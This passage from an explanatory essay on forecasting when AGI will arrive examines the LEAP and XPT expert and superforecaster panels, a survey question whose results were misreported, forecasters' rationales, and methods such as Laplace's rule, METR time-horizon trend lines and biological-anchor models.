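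The institute looked for people whom policymakers would be likely to consult, such as highly cited AI researchers, contributors to leading models and think tank staff. Its lists had 4,013 names, and Murphy and colleagues count 280 participants from them, or 7%, compared with a 10% response rate in AI Impacts' latest round. The total of 339 may be larger because it includes people whom other invitees recommended. To correct for uneven participation, the institute gives more weight to groups that make up a smaller share of the panel than of the original lists. This didn't change the main findings, but weighting can correct only for characteristics the institute can observe, not for a tendency of people with certain views about AI to decline.

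Those who take part put in considerably more work than survey respondents. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90. The three surveys had 18 questions in total, so the median expert spent about seven minutes on each question, including the time to write a rationale. Pay depends partly on accuracy, which the institute measures with scoring rules similar to the Brier score.

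The panelists also see background information and past figures for each question, which can help or mislead them. When the institute asked what share of American working hours would involve generative AI in 2030, it showed them a current figure of 2%, and their median forecast was 18%. A later version of the study behind the 2% figure implied about 4%. It is unknown what the panelists would have forecast if they had seen the newer figure.

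Because LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, its results can distinguish a change of mind from a change in who is answering, which AI Impacts' headline dates cannot do. In summer 2025 and again in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. On this scale, electricity, a "technology of the century", is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. The institute reports that among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their first answer.

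### LEAP's date for AGI

LEAP's date of 2050 for AGI comes from the same April–May 2026 survey, the panel's eighth wave. The date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the chance conditional on arrival before 2100 reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). The experts' conditional chance was 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so if it rises evenly between those years, the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057, roughly seven years after LEAP's date. Superforecasters also thought AGI before 2100 was 80% likely, and their conditional median was 2047, which implies an overall chance of about 40% by then.

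Multiplying group medians can give a result far from the median of the experts' own estimates. Suppose three experts give AGI a 90%, 80% and 30% chance of arriving before 2100. If it does arrive by then, they give it a 50%, 30% and 90% chance, respectively, of arriving by 2050. (The third might think that present methods will either succeed soon or fail for good.) The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the experts' own chances of arrival by 2050 are 45%, 24% and 27%, with a median of 27%. The institute could avoid this problem by multiplying each person's answers before taking the median.

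The definition is also somewhat unclear. In its main text, the Forecasting Research Institute compares AI with the 90th-percentile professional, but in a footnote it describes a system that outperforms "the top human performance" on most non-physical work tasks. The footnote's standard is higher, so a panelist who had it in mind would have reason to give a later date.

LEAP's date of about 2057 is hard to reconcile with AI Impacts' surveys. LEAP's AGI is in most respects easier to achieve than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), because it excludes physical work and may cost up to five times as much as human labour. Yet AI Impacts' respondents, answering 16 months earlier, gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2042. The presence of economists and policy specialists on LEAP's panel probably doesn't explain the difference, since Murphy and colleagues found that different kinds of experts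 rarely gave significantly different answers. The wording may matter more, because LEAP's definition requires AI to outperform professionals "in every primarily non-physical occupation", and AI Impacts also got much later dates when it asked about occupations instead of tasks (2098 in its latest round).

In the XPT, superforecasters expected advanced AI 14 years later than experts did. In LEAP, they expect AGI three years earlier than experts do, if it comes this century. They also expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success in 2028, while experts expect this in 2030. It is therefore no longer safe to say that superforecasters have longer timelines than experts. The forecasts don't show that any particular superforecaster changed their mind, because the two projects had different participants and asked different questions.

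The next two waves, the ninth (19 May to 10 June 2026) and the tenth (16 June to 7 July), produced no new date for AGI. Both asked panelists to forecast what would follow if AI progress by 2030 were slow or rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that, if progress is rapid, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050, compared with about 2% a year over the past two decades. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) puts the median expert's estimate of the chance that an AI catastrophe kills over a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 10% after rapid progress and 2% after slow progress. These forecasts don't indicate how likely either scenario is.

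### Asking a panel what the panel will say

In its first wave, LEAP did ask indirectly how likely such scenarios were. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress and predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each as the best match for the state of AI at the end of 2030. The average answer for "rapid" was 23%, which Murphy and colleagues at first misreported as the scenario's probability.

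The pseudonymous critic titotal shows in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that the institute confused three quantities. The main text of its report gave the probability of rapid progress, a footnote described the probability that panelists would choose "rapid", and the survey asked for the share of panelists who would choose it.

Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She thinks the panel would call it rapid 90% of the time if it happened, and 20% of the time if it didn't. She should then give the panel's choosing "rapid" a probability of

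0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 0.36,

which is well above her 23% for the scenario itself.

On a question about vote shares, she might expect 90% of panelists to vote "rapid" in one case and 20% in the other. Her average expectation is again 36%, although she doesn't expect the vote to come out anywhere near that. Her best answer is still 36% under LEAP's scoring, which uses squared errors. If the institute scored the plain size of the error instead, her best answer would be 20%, because she thinks progress probably won't be rapid.

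Nobody can therefore infer a belief about AI from the published 23%. A person who expected the panel to vote without error could give that answer because she thought rapid progress had a 23% chance, while a person who shared the assumptions about voting of the panelist above would give it if she thought the chance was only about 4%.

Many panelists probably did no such calculation. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly scenario descriptions, and did not end with a reminder of what panelists were being asked. One respondent, the superforecaster David Mathers, said afterwards that he had misread it. The published average may therefore mix answers to two or three different questions.

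The institute has since corrected the three passages that misdescribed the question, though copies with the old wording still circulate. Ezra Karger of the institute defended the design, arguing that even a stubborn expert who would call any outcome "rapid" can usefully predict what his colleagues will say, and that researchers can reward him for being right. titotal replies that a single number cannot separate the expert's view of AI from his view of his colleagues, and would first ask panelists how likely each scenario is, then what the panel will say. Karger and titotal agree that the mistake leaves most of LEAP's findings intact. But the misdescribed question was one of the few, out of 18, that dealt with AI progress as a whole, and it was among the most quotable.

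Another objection concerned the scenarios themselves. Even the slow one has household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher by the end of 2030, and a commenter under titotal's post gave such progress less than one chance in a thousand. Anyone who expects less progress than the slow scenario describes still has to predict votes for "slow", because it is the lowest option. Some people, however, told the institute that the slow scenario had already come true. If informed people disagree this much about whether a description fits the present, a vote in 2030 will partly measure how panelists read the descriptions.

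A panel's opinion can settle a question that has no agreed test, and it can show who predicts expert opinion well, but it cannot reveal a mistake that most of the panel shares. The AGI question avoids the confusion over vote shares because it asks for the probability that a majority will agree. But its dates still depend on both when AI will reach the standard and how quickly the panel will recognise it. The right answer would be later than the arrival of AGI if the panel were slow to recognise it, and earlier if new products impressed the panel too easily.

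The institute has promised to run LEAP for at least three years, until mid-2028, but the median year in its AGI forecast is 2050. Unless someone keeps the panel going for decades, there will be no vote to score most of these forecasts against, and rewards for accuracy will have to be based on LEAP's nearer-term questions.

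## The reasons forecasters give

The XPT and LEAP both ask people to explain their forecasts. The XPT's teams did so jointly, while LEAP's panelists write individually. Murphy and colleagues analysed 1.7 million words of the LEAP panelists' explanations. Experts wrote only about 460,000 of those words, and most of the rest probably came from the 1,400 members of the public, since there were only 60 superforecasters. An expert's rationale averages 92 words, which is enough for an argument or two but rarely for a calculation that a reader could repeat. About 47% of superforecasters' rationales run to more than 100 words, compared with 25% of experts'.

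### Arguments for early and late dates

Hadshar lists the arguments about AI timelines made in the XPT and quotes the team summaries they come from, but does not count how often each argument came up. The quotations come from nine teams, so the number of teams quoted for each argument roughly indicates how common it was.

| Argument | Favours | Teams quoted |
|---|---|---|
| Present methods will not be enough without new breakthroughs | Later dates | 7 |
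| Recent progress is impressive | Earlier dates | 5 |
| Past forecasts about AI were too optimistic | Later dates | 5 |
| One system will struggle to do many different things well | Later dates | 4 |
| A catastrophe may interrupt progress | Later dates | 3 |
| Making present systems larger may be enough | Earlier dates | 2 |
| Many tasks lack the data to train AI on | Later dates | 2 |
| Spending and computing power cannot keep growing so fast | Later dates | 2 |

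These numbers are minimums, since a team may have made an argument that Hadshar did not quote. Some quotations come from answers to questions about AI catastrophes or computing power, where forecasters mentioned timelines in passing.

One team traced its members' disagreement to how far back they looked. Members who gave early dates extrapolated from the models of the previous year or two, while those who gave late dates considered about 75 years of AI research, during which many optimistic predictions had failed to allow for obstacles. The team did not explain how much weight to give recent fast progress relative to the longer record, although the choice of date depends on it.

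Arguments about computing power mostly concerned the scaling hypothesis, the idea that AI needs no further theoretical breakthroughs, only larger systems with more computing power and data. A team that doubted it pointed out that earlier AI methods had also improved quickly and then reached their limits. Such growth follows an S-shaped curve, and nobody can tell from the steep early part when it will level off. Another team objected that scaling would become too expensive, citing an AI Impacts calculation that spending on computing power would reach $200 billion by 2023 or 2024 if it kept growing as it had up to 2018. That is more than the budget of even the biggest companies. This is a reason to expect one trend to slow by a particular time, but it does not show how much AI progress would slow with it.

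Several teams named abilities that AI lacked, especially the ability to combine many skills in one system. Another team replied that one system could already do diverse tasks, citing Gato, a 2022 DeepMind model that could play video games, caption images and control a robot arm. Some forecasters expected the last part of the problem to be the hardest. They compared AI to driverless cars, where the first 90% of the problem had taken about 10% of the work.

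A few reasons for late dates had little to do with what AI would be able to do. Two teams thought that researchers might not bother with *Montezuma's Revenge*, the video game in the XPT's list of tests. One team gave "never" as the upper end of its 90% range because it put the chance of human extinction by distant dates above 5%. A 90% range leaves 5% at each end, so if the chance that the event never happens is greater than 5%, the upper end cannot be a year. Forecasters cited war as a reason for both later and earlier dates, since it might halt research or start an arms race. One team suggested that humanity might live in a simulation whose makers would prevent it from building AGI.

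Some forecasters relied on other people's forecasts. One team argued that Ajeya Cotra, who had written a long report on AI timelines, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil had studied the question at length, and that Metaculus had a solid record. It thought that deferring to them somewhat might be wise without strong arguments to the contrary. Two other teams cited Kurzweil as a forecaster whose predictions had failed, and the first team itself thought Metaculus users underestimated how hard it would be for AI to generalise. This is the only team quoted as deferring to named forecasters for an early date, but its summary shows how one group can adopt another's date without any new evidence.

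Hadshar's list does not include slow adoption, a common reason to expect modest economic effects from AI. The XPT question was about when a system would be trained, tested and publicly known, so the speed of business adoption was irrelevant. Adoption speed does matter for some of LEAP's questions, such as what share of American working hours will involve generative AI.

### What a shared number can hide

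LEAP panelists can give a range as well as a best guess on many questions, so researchers can separate uncertainty from disagreement. Across these questions, Murphy and colleagues attribute 49% of the variance in the pooled forecasts to uncertainty within each person's forecast (the average of the individual variances) and 51% to disagreement between people (the variance of the individual means). If panelists all agreed on a central estimate but each stayed as unsure as before, about half of the variance would remain.

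People with similar forecasts may still have different reasons for them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that some panelists in LEAP's fourth wave, on AI research and development, thought high company valuations and rapid data centre construction were signs of a bubble. Others expected AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, to let companies increase their revenue greatly without hiring. A panelist from each group could give the same forecast for next year's investment, but their forecasts for 2035 might differ widely, and only the second would be surprised by a crash.

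In its eighth wave, which produced the 2050 date for AGI, LEAP also asked what would enable or block AGI by 2040. The answers are directly relevant to the reasoning behind the 2050 date. But the Forecasting Research Institute's summary for general readers gives dates and percentages and leaves the analysis of rationales to a longer report on LEAP's website, so more people see the date than the reasons for it.

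Summaries can also change the meaning of a forecast. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects to the institute's blog post on the fifth wave, which asked when AI would beat superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark. Good Judgment says that the full report gives a very different picture from the post, and that "bullish" is the wrong word for superforecasters' views. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but anyone can check its complaint by comparing the post with the report.

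### Whether present methods are enough

The XPT teams' most common argument, that present methods will not suffice, had wide support in a larger survey. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, polled its community for a report on the future of AI research. *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, an article on the technology news site The Decoder, reports that 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to lead to AGI. The question covered current AI approaches in general, not only the language models mentioned in the article's title.

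Of the 475 respondents to the AAAI (2025) survey, 67% worked mainly in academia, 19% worked in corporate research and about 20% were students. But many of the questions went only to people who chose the topic. Slightly over 55% chose the questions on reasoning, and 31% chose those on embodied AI (AI with a physical body). If AGI was also an optional topic, the 76% comes from a smaller group with a particular interest in it.

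According to The Decoder, the 24 researchers who led the AAAI study thought AI was weak at long-term planning and causal reasoning, could not learn continuously, and lacked the structured memory of past events that people have. Many respondents also doubted that learning from data would be enough. Of those who answered the questions about reasoning, 61.8% thought that symbolic techniques, which use explicit rules and logic, would have to make up at least half of a system with human-level reasoning.

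These answers do not imply a date, because a researcher who thinks AGI needs a new idea may expect that idea next year or next century. In December 2024, AI Impacts' respondents gave machines an even chance of outdoing humans at every task by 2042. The two results are compatible if most researchers expect the missing breakthroughs within about two decades. The AAAI question also becomes harder to interpret as methods change. Companies have added new kinds of training to language models, and people can reasonably disagree about whether the result is a larger version of the old approach or a new one.

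The list of missing abilities is easier to check, and parts of it may already be out of date. AAAI published its report in March 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on 8 May 2026, when METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its measurements, the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% success rose from 1.5 hours to 3 hours and 6 minutes. These tasks test only one kind of planning, and they don't test continuous learning or memory. But someone who based a late date on AI's inability to carry out long tasks should now move that date somewhat earlier.

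### How one forecaster's date moved

Few forecasters have published enough dates to show how their reasons and numbers change together. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, is an exception. He leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, in April 2025. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the dates by which he thought, at different times, that there was an even chance of AGI.

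| When he gave the forecast | Even chance by | What is known about the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | The project's inference from a 30% chance by 2040 |
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | The project's inference from a 40% chance by 2040 |
| November 2020 | 2030 | Concerned a "point of no return" |
| August 2021 to early 2022 | 2029 | No reason for the change |
| December 2022 to January 2025 | 2027 | One version concerned the automation of 99% of fully remote jobs |
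| February to April 2025 | 2028 | An argument by two colleagues, discussed below |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | Broad agreement with another forecaster, Ryan Greenblatt |
| November 2025 | 2030 | Progress somewhat slower than in *AI 2027* |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | No separate reason |

Kokotajlo's date moved about 20 years earlier between 2018 and early 2020, and about another 20 years earlier by the end of 2020. The project gives no reason for either change. The second change, from 2050 to 2030, may have been smaller than it looks, because the 2050 date is a guess from a single probability and a point of no return could come before AGI. The later dates are more reliable. In January 2025 Kokotajlo expected AGI in about two and a half years, and a year later he expected it in almost five. The project published newer forecasts in April 2026.

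Newspaper reports on the 2025 revisions made Kokotajlo's change of mind look larger than it was. The project's earlier forecast had 2027 as the single most likely year, but Kokotajlo's median, the year by which he thought AGI as likely as not, was 2028. *The Guardian*, *The Washington Post* and others compared 2027 with the output of a new model, whose website showed results based on the median assumptions of Kokotajlo's colleague Eli Lifland, so they were comparing different statistics and different people's views.

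In February 2025, Kokotajlo moved his date from 2027 to 2028. He gave "lots of reasons", the most important being a "benchmarks and gaps" argument that Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic had been developing. The argument starts with an estimate of when AI will reach top scores on a set of research tasks, then adds time for the differences between those tasks and real work. Kokotajlo said it had probably convinced him because "my intuitions have been shaped by events like the pretraining slowdown", meaning the apparent decline in gains from training ever larger models on ever more text.

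By his account, his date came from his intuitions rather than from the argument he gave. If he was right about himself, a critic could refute the benchmarks-and-gaps argument without changing his date, because his intuitions would lead him to another argument for 2028. News that pretraining had recovered might bring his date forward again, even if the argument stayed the same. A reader would need to know about his intuitions to predict what would change his mind, but most written rationales leave intuitions out.

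The cause of a belief can still be good evidence for it. A slowdown in pretraining, for example, bears on when AGI will arrive, even if no one has built it into an argument. Other causes are harder to defend. Lifland moved his median from 2038 to 2035 in the first half of 2024 and writes that he has forgotten why, though he thinks it was at least partly because he had spent time around people with shorter timelines. Those people may have known things he didn't, but he might have moved towards their view even if they had known nothing he didn't. In 2021, when his median was 2060, he had instead discounted early dates because he thought the AI field attracted people who believed in them.

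The same line of work also moved Lifland's and Kokotajlo's forecasts in opposite directions. Early versions of the model that Lifland was helping to develop gave earlier dates than he had expected, and by December 2024 his median had moved up to 2032. Two months later, the benchmarks-and-gaps argument led Kokotajlo to make his date a year later. A sound argument should move two people in opposite directions if they start on either side of its conclusion, so nobody can classify an argument as a reason for "short" or "long" timelines without knowing what the forecaster believed before.

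### Do good reasons go with accurate forecasts?

Researchers cannot yet check rationales about AGI against outcomes, but they have done so for questions about world politics and economics. *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, 2022) studied tournaments sponsored by the American intelligence community. One data set contained 27,507 rationales written in 2019 by 485 people recruited online. The other covered 69,263 forecasts from the 2010–15 tournament in which researchers first identified superforecasters.

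Karvetski and colleagues looked for two habits in what forecasters wrote. The first was using a comparison class, the set of similar past cases behind a base rate. One question in 2019 asked whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer missile that summer. One forecaster used no comparison class and wrote about Kim Jong Un's need for attention when he feels ignored. Another noted that the last known launch of this kind had been in 2017, which gives at least the start of a base rate. The second habit was dialectical complexity, or weighing considerations that conflict. Software scored this from the text and distinguished it from listing more reasons for the same conclusion.

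Forecasters who used more comparison classes tended to be more accurate, as did those who scored higher on dialectical complexity. The correlation between use of comparison classes and accuracy was 0.18 in the 2019 data and 0.32 in the older data, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For dialectical complexity, the correlations were 0.20 and 0.28. These relationships are modest. If use of comparison classes and accuracy both follow a bell curve, picking whichever of two forecasters uses more comparison classes would identify the more accurate one about 56% of the time in the 2019 data and 60% in the older data, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Forecasters who used more tentative words, such as "perhaps", also tended to be more accurate in the 2019 data, but there was almost no relationship in the older data.

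Karvetski and colleagues compared the average features of each person's rationales with that person's overall accuracy. Their results show that accurate forecasters tend to write in a certain way, but not that a person's better-argued forecasts are more accurate than their others. Their program for finding comparison classes also relied on typical words, such as "average", "last" and "year", and could not assess whether the chosen cases were relevant. Finding relevant cases is the main difficulty with AGI. Forecasters can compare a possible North Korean missile launch with the country's many earlier ones, but for AGI they have to decide whether to use electricity, driverless cars or the failed predictions of the past 75 years.

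One experiment suggests that judging forecasters on their rationales does little to improve their accuracy. The organisers told some forecasters that they would be judged on how well their reasons followed a set of guidelines, which began with comparison classes. In the tournament's fourth year, trained teams judged this way wrote an average of 73 words per rationale, compared with 54 for other trained teams, but were about equally accurate. Karvetski and colleagues estimated that judging rationales improved accuracy by 0.04 standard deviations across all groups, compared with 0.09 for training.

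Forecasters' reports of their own methods were also unreliable. In the fourth year, they could tick a box to show that they had used a comparison class. Their answers correlated at only 0.29 with what the program found in their texts. The program's findings correlated at 0.33 with accuracy, while the forecasters' answers correlated at only 0.15. Some of the mismatch may come from errors by the program, and some forecasters may have used a comparison class without writing about it. But the forecasters were describing reasoning they had just done, on questions much simpler than AGI, so an account of why someone changed their timeline years ago deserves less trust.

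### What a rationale should let a reader check

Some practitioners complain that forecasting platforms produce good numbers but poor explanations. Tournaments make this likely because organisers need dozens of questions to tell skill from luck, and they mostly score the numbers. A competitor with 30 to 50 questions gains more by avoiding a large mistake on each than by working one out in full, and gains little by writing down the reasoning. Averaging adds to the problem, because a crowd's median comes with hundreds of partial rationales, some of which contradict each other, instead of a single explanation.

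The most basic use of a rationale is to let readers check the facts behind a forecast. The XPT team that cited AI Impacts on the cost of computing power gave a sum, a year and a source, so readers could look up what companies later spent. Another team's claim that progress has been "massively successful" is too vague to check.

A reader should also be able to see how the reasons lead to the number. One XPT forecast gave a 55% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and a 100% chance by 2050. According to its rationale, a global catastrophe was the most likely way for this not to happen by 2050 or later. A 100% forecast rules out such a catastrophe, so either the number or the reason needs to change. Other reasons fit almost any number. Another team gave forecasts of close to 0% by 2030, 15–40% by 2050 and about 70% by 2100, and remarked that predictions tend to be wildly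 optimistic. That remark would have supported much lower or higher figures equally well.

The forecast Lifland made in January 2026 is easier to break into steps. He starts from the output of the AI Futures Project's model and adds about a year and a half to the date of the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its coding AI. He subtracts about a year and a half from the model's AGI date because the model leaves out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy, both of which he expects to speed up the last stages. Together, his adjustments shorten the gap between the two milestones by roughly three years. A reader who accepts the model but doubts that hardware research will matter so soon can undo part of the second adjustment and get a later date for AGI.

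## Base rates, trend lines and explicit models

Lifland can adjust his forecast in steps because his model has separate parts. Other forecasters start from something much simpler, such as a count of the years without success or a line through past measurements. These rough methods require judgment even though they look objective, because someone has to choose when the count begins or how steep the line is.

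### Counting failures

Laplace's rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the eighteenth century, estimates the chance of something that has never happened. It assumes that every year has the same unknown chance of success, *p*, and that before the first year all values of *p* from 0 to 1 are equally likely. Averaged over those values, the chance of *n* failures in a row is 1/(*n* + 1). Dividing the chance of *n* + *m* failures by the chance of *n* gives the chance that *m* more years will fail after *n* have already done so:

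(*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1).

The chance of at least one success in those *m* years is therefore *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1). AI became a field of research in 1956, so on most definitions it had gone 70 years without AGI by 2026. The rule gives a 10/81 chance, or about 12%, of AGI in the next ten years, and an even chance by 2097. That is one year before the date AI Impacts' respondents gave for FAOL in their latest round.

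The calculation requires no knowledge of AI, but its result depends on the starting year. Someone who counts from 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests, has only 14 failures and gets 10/25, or 40%. The rule also gives absurd answers for the early years. In 1956 it would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance of arriving within ten.

The rule also gives every year equal weight, even though the field was tiny in 1960 and is now one of the world's largest industrial projects. If the total amount of AI research ever done doubles every ten years, the next decade will contain as much research as the previous 70 years combined. Counting units of research instead of years then makes *m* about equal to *n*, and raises the chance of success in the next decade from 12% to about 50%.

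Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, tried to repair the rule. He defined AGI as a program that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors*, a guide from a research group that tracks trends in AI, explains that he kept Laplace's picture of repeated attempts with a constant unknown chance, but let the forecaster choose what Laplace had fixed. If *f* is the chance of success on the first attempt, the chance on the next attempt after *n* failures is

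1 / (1/*f* + *n*/*v*).

Here *v* is the number of "virtual successes", which controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. Setting *f* to 1/2 and *v* to 1 gives Laplace's rule. Lowering *f* to 1/300 while keeping *v* at 1 reduces the chance of AGI in the next ten years, after 70 years without it, from 12% to 2.6% (10/379).

The forecaster also chooses when the attempts began and what counts as one. An attempt can be a calendar year, or a fixed percentage increase in research effort or computing power. Under the second definition, a decade of rapid growth contains more attempts than a decade of slow growth, which is how Davidson allows for growing inputs. His central estimate was about an 8% chance that AGI would arrive by 2036, and other plausible choices gave 1% to 18%.

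He based his choices on common sense and the history of other technologies. But in the report, published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, he explains that he sometimes worked backwards, judging what chance of AGI by some year would be reasonable and limiting the inputs to fit. The 8% therefore depends partly on what he already thought.

The method deliberately leaves out how capable AI has become. Seventy years of failure count the same whether researchers have made little progress or have nearly finished. A commenter on the forum copy, *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, showed how much the choice of rule matters by giving another argument that uses no knowledge of AI. If the number of people interested in AI timing grows exponentially until AGI arrives, half of all such people will live during the last doubling, so anyone asking the question now should expect AGI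 to be near.

### Extending a trend line

Trend extrapolation does use evidence of how capable AI has become. The usual measure is the length of the tasks AI can complete, based on how long they take humans. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls this the time horizon and estimates it from more than a hundred software tasks. An 80% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts a system will succeed 80% of the time.

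When LEAP's eighth wave opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. To reach eight hours, it had to double log₂(8/1.5) = 2.4 times. A straight extrapolation puts that in February 2027 if the horizon doubles every four months, or September 2027 if it doubles every seven. The median superforecaster in LEAP said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

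LEAP's panelists also forecast the longest 80% horizon at the end of 2026, and the median expert's answer was 3.4 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. That is almost exactly what a seven-month doubling time implies. Reaching eight hours from there takes only 1.2 more doublings, so if it takes until 2030, each doubling lasts between about two and a half and three and a quarter years. Together, the median answers imply that the slower of the two trends holds for eight months and that progress then becomes four or five times slower. No single expert need have believed this, since the medians come from separate questions, and some experts may have doubted that METR would still be measuring. But anyone who gave both answers needs a reason to expect the slowdown.

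The extrapolation is sensitive to its starting point. On 8 May, METR added a measurement of 3 hours and 6 minutes for the Mythos preview. Eight hours is 1.4 doublings from there, so the trend would reach it in October 2026 at four months per doubling and in February 2027 at seven. Starting from this one measurement instead makes the forecast roughly four to seven months earlier.

Choosing a doubling time takes more judgement. METR first estimated seven months, but the forum post *METR Time Horizons* calculates from METR's January 2026 update that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. The post predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027. It argues that companies have been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, training in which models practise tasks and get rewarded for success, and cannot keep doing so once it takes up a sizeable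 share of their computing budgets. Kokotajlo made the same argument in December 2025, though he also thought the recent speed-up might be the beginning of a much steeper curve, which would fit the same data but lead to a very different date.

The measurements have weaknesses too, some of which Kokotajlo lists in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). The people METR timed on the longer tasks tended to be more skilled than those it timed on shorter ones. Because of the way METR fits its curve, a model that gets better at some tasks can end up with a shorter horizon. Daniel Filan, who worked at METR at the time, pointed out in AXRP's *50*, an episode of his podcast on AI safety research, that the human times come from people who succeeded. A task therefore counts as a one-hour task even if only one person in 10,000 can do it in an hour.

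Long tasks are the largest difficulty. METR must write each task and then pay skilled people to do it, so longer tasks cost more. It regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current set of tasks. Kokotajlo worried that METR would more or less give up by 2027, just when forecasters would most want to know whether horizons were still growing steadily or had begun to rise sharply.

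The AI Futures Project extrapolated the revenue of leading AI companies as well as benchmark results. That revenue was about $20 billion in late 2025 and growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The project gives this extrapolation some weight but admits there is "something silly" about it, because every earlier fast-growing technology sector levelled off. No one knows what level of revenue would indicate AGI, either. As a rule of thumb, the project expects a trend to last about as long again as it has lasted so far, so it would trust the time-horizon trend for a few more years but not for thirty. It also guesses that extrapolation has a better record than intuition, which can be checked against forecasts whose dates have passed.

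### Biological anchors

Forecasting AGI from a trend line requires an endpoint, and no benchmark provides one. Some older forecasts used the estimated computing speed of the human brain. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how many operations per second the brain performs and predicted that AI would reach human level by 2010, when he expected supercomputers to match that speed. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, used similar reasoning around 2000 and arrived at the late 2020s.

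Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, usually called "biological anchors", changed the question from how much computation it takes to run a brain to how much it takes to train one. Cotra first estimated that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, then used several methods to estimate the computation needed to train an AI system of comparable ability. The lowest estimate was about 10²⁴ operations, which is what a human brain performs in the roughly billion seconds it takes to grow up. The highest was perhaps 10⁴¹, the total performed by all the nervous systems in the evolutionary history that produced humans. Her estimates for training neural networks of roughly the brain's size fell between these anchors. Because the lowest and highest anchors differ by a factor of 10¹⁷, she had to decide how much weight to give each one, largely by judgement.

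Cotra's last step was to estimate when a developer could afford the computation. Chips get cheaper, companies spend more, and better algorithms get the same result from fewer operations. Suppose that training would take 10³⁰ operations with current algorithms and that the largest training run so far used 10²⁴, a gap of six powers of ten. If the three trends together close half a power of ten a year, the gap will close in 12 years. At a quarter of a power a year, it will take 24. Cotra repeated this calculation over the whole range of requirements to get a probability for each year. Her median was 2050 for "transformative AI", meaning AI with at least as great an effect as the Industrial Revolution.

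Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute later put the XPT's forecasts into a model of this kind, Epoch AI's 2023 Direct Approach model, to see what they would imply. The model resembles Cotra's but estimates the required computation from scaling laws, the measured relationship between the size of a training run and a model's performance. The researchers used the XPT forecasters' values for the inputs the XPT had asked about and kept Epoch's values for the rest.

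| | Epoch's default inputs | XPT superforecasters' inputs | XPT experts' inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress, in powers of ten per year | 0.21–0.65 | 0.09–0.2 | 0.15–0.23 |
| Cost of the largest training run | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |
| Yearly growth in that cost | 34–91% | 6–11% | 6–20% |
| Resulting median for transformative AI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Resulting chance by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |
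| Forecasters' direct answer for 2070 | None | 3.75% | 16% |

Spending growth made the most difference to the results, followed closely by algorithmic progress. Epoch's inputs extend past trends, while the XPT's forecasters mostly expected those trends to weaken. One team noted that training costs seemed to have been stuck at around $10 million for a few years. On algorithms, another team calculated that efficiency at recognising images had doubled about every 16 months, or 0.23 powers of ten a year. The superforecasters' whole range lies below that figure, and the experts' range only just reaches it. (The ranges are not strictly comparable, because Epoch's should contain the truth 80% of the time and the XPT's 90%.)

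The gap between the last two rows of the table is harder to explain. Superforecasters' own inputs implied a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but when asked directly they gave it less than 4%. They may have rejected the model's central assumption that enough computation will produce transformative AI. The definitions may also have differed, since the direct question required a jump in world output. It's also possible that they never compared the two sets of answers. The exercise doesn't establish which figure is more accurate, but it does reveal a discrepancy to ask superforecasters about.

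Later models added a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model gave AGI by 2040 with the settings he chose at the time. Computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than he assumed. According to the AI Futures Project, the model's median with current data is in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

### The AI Futures model

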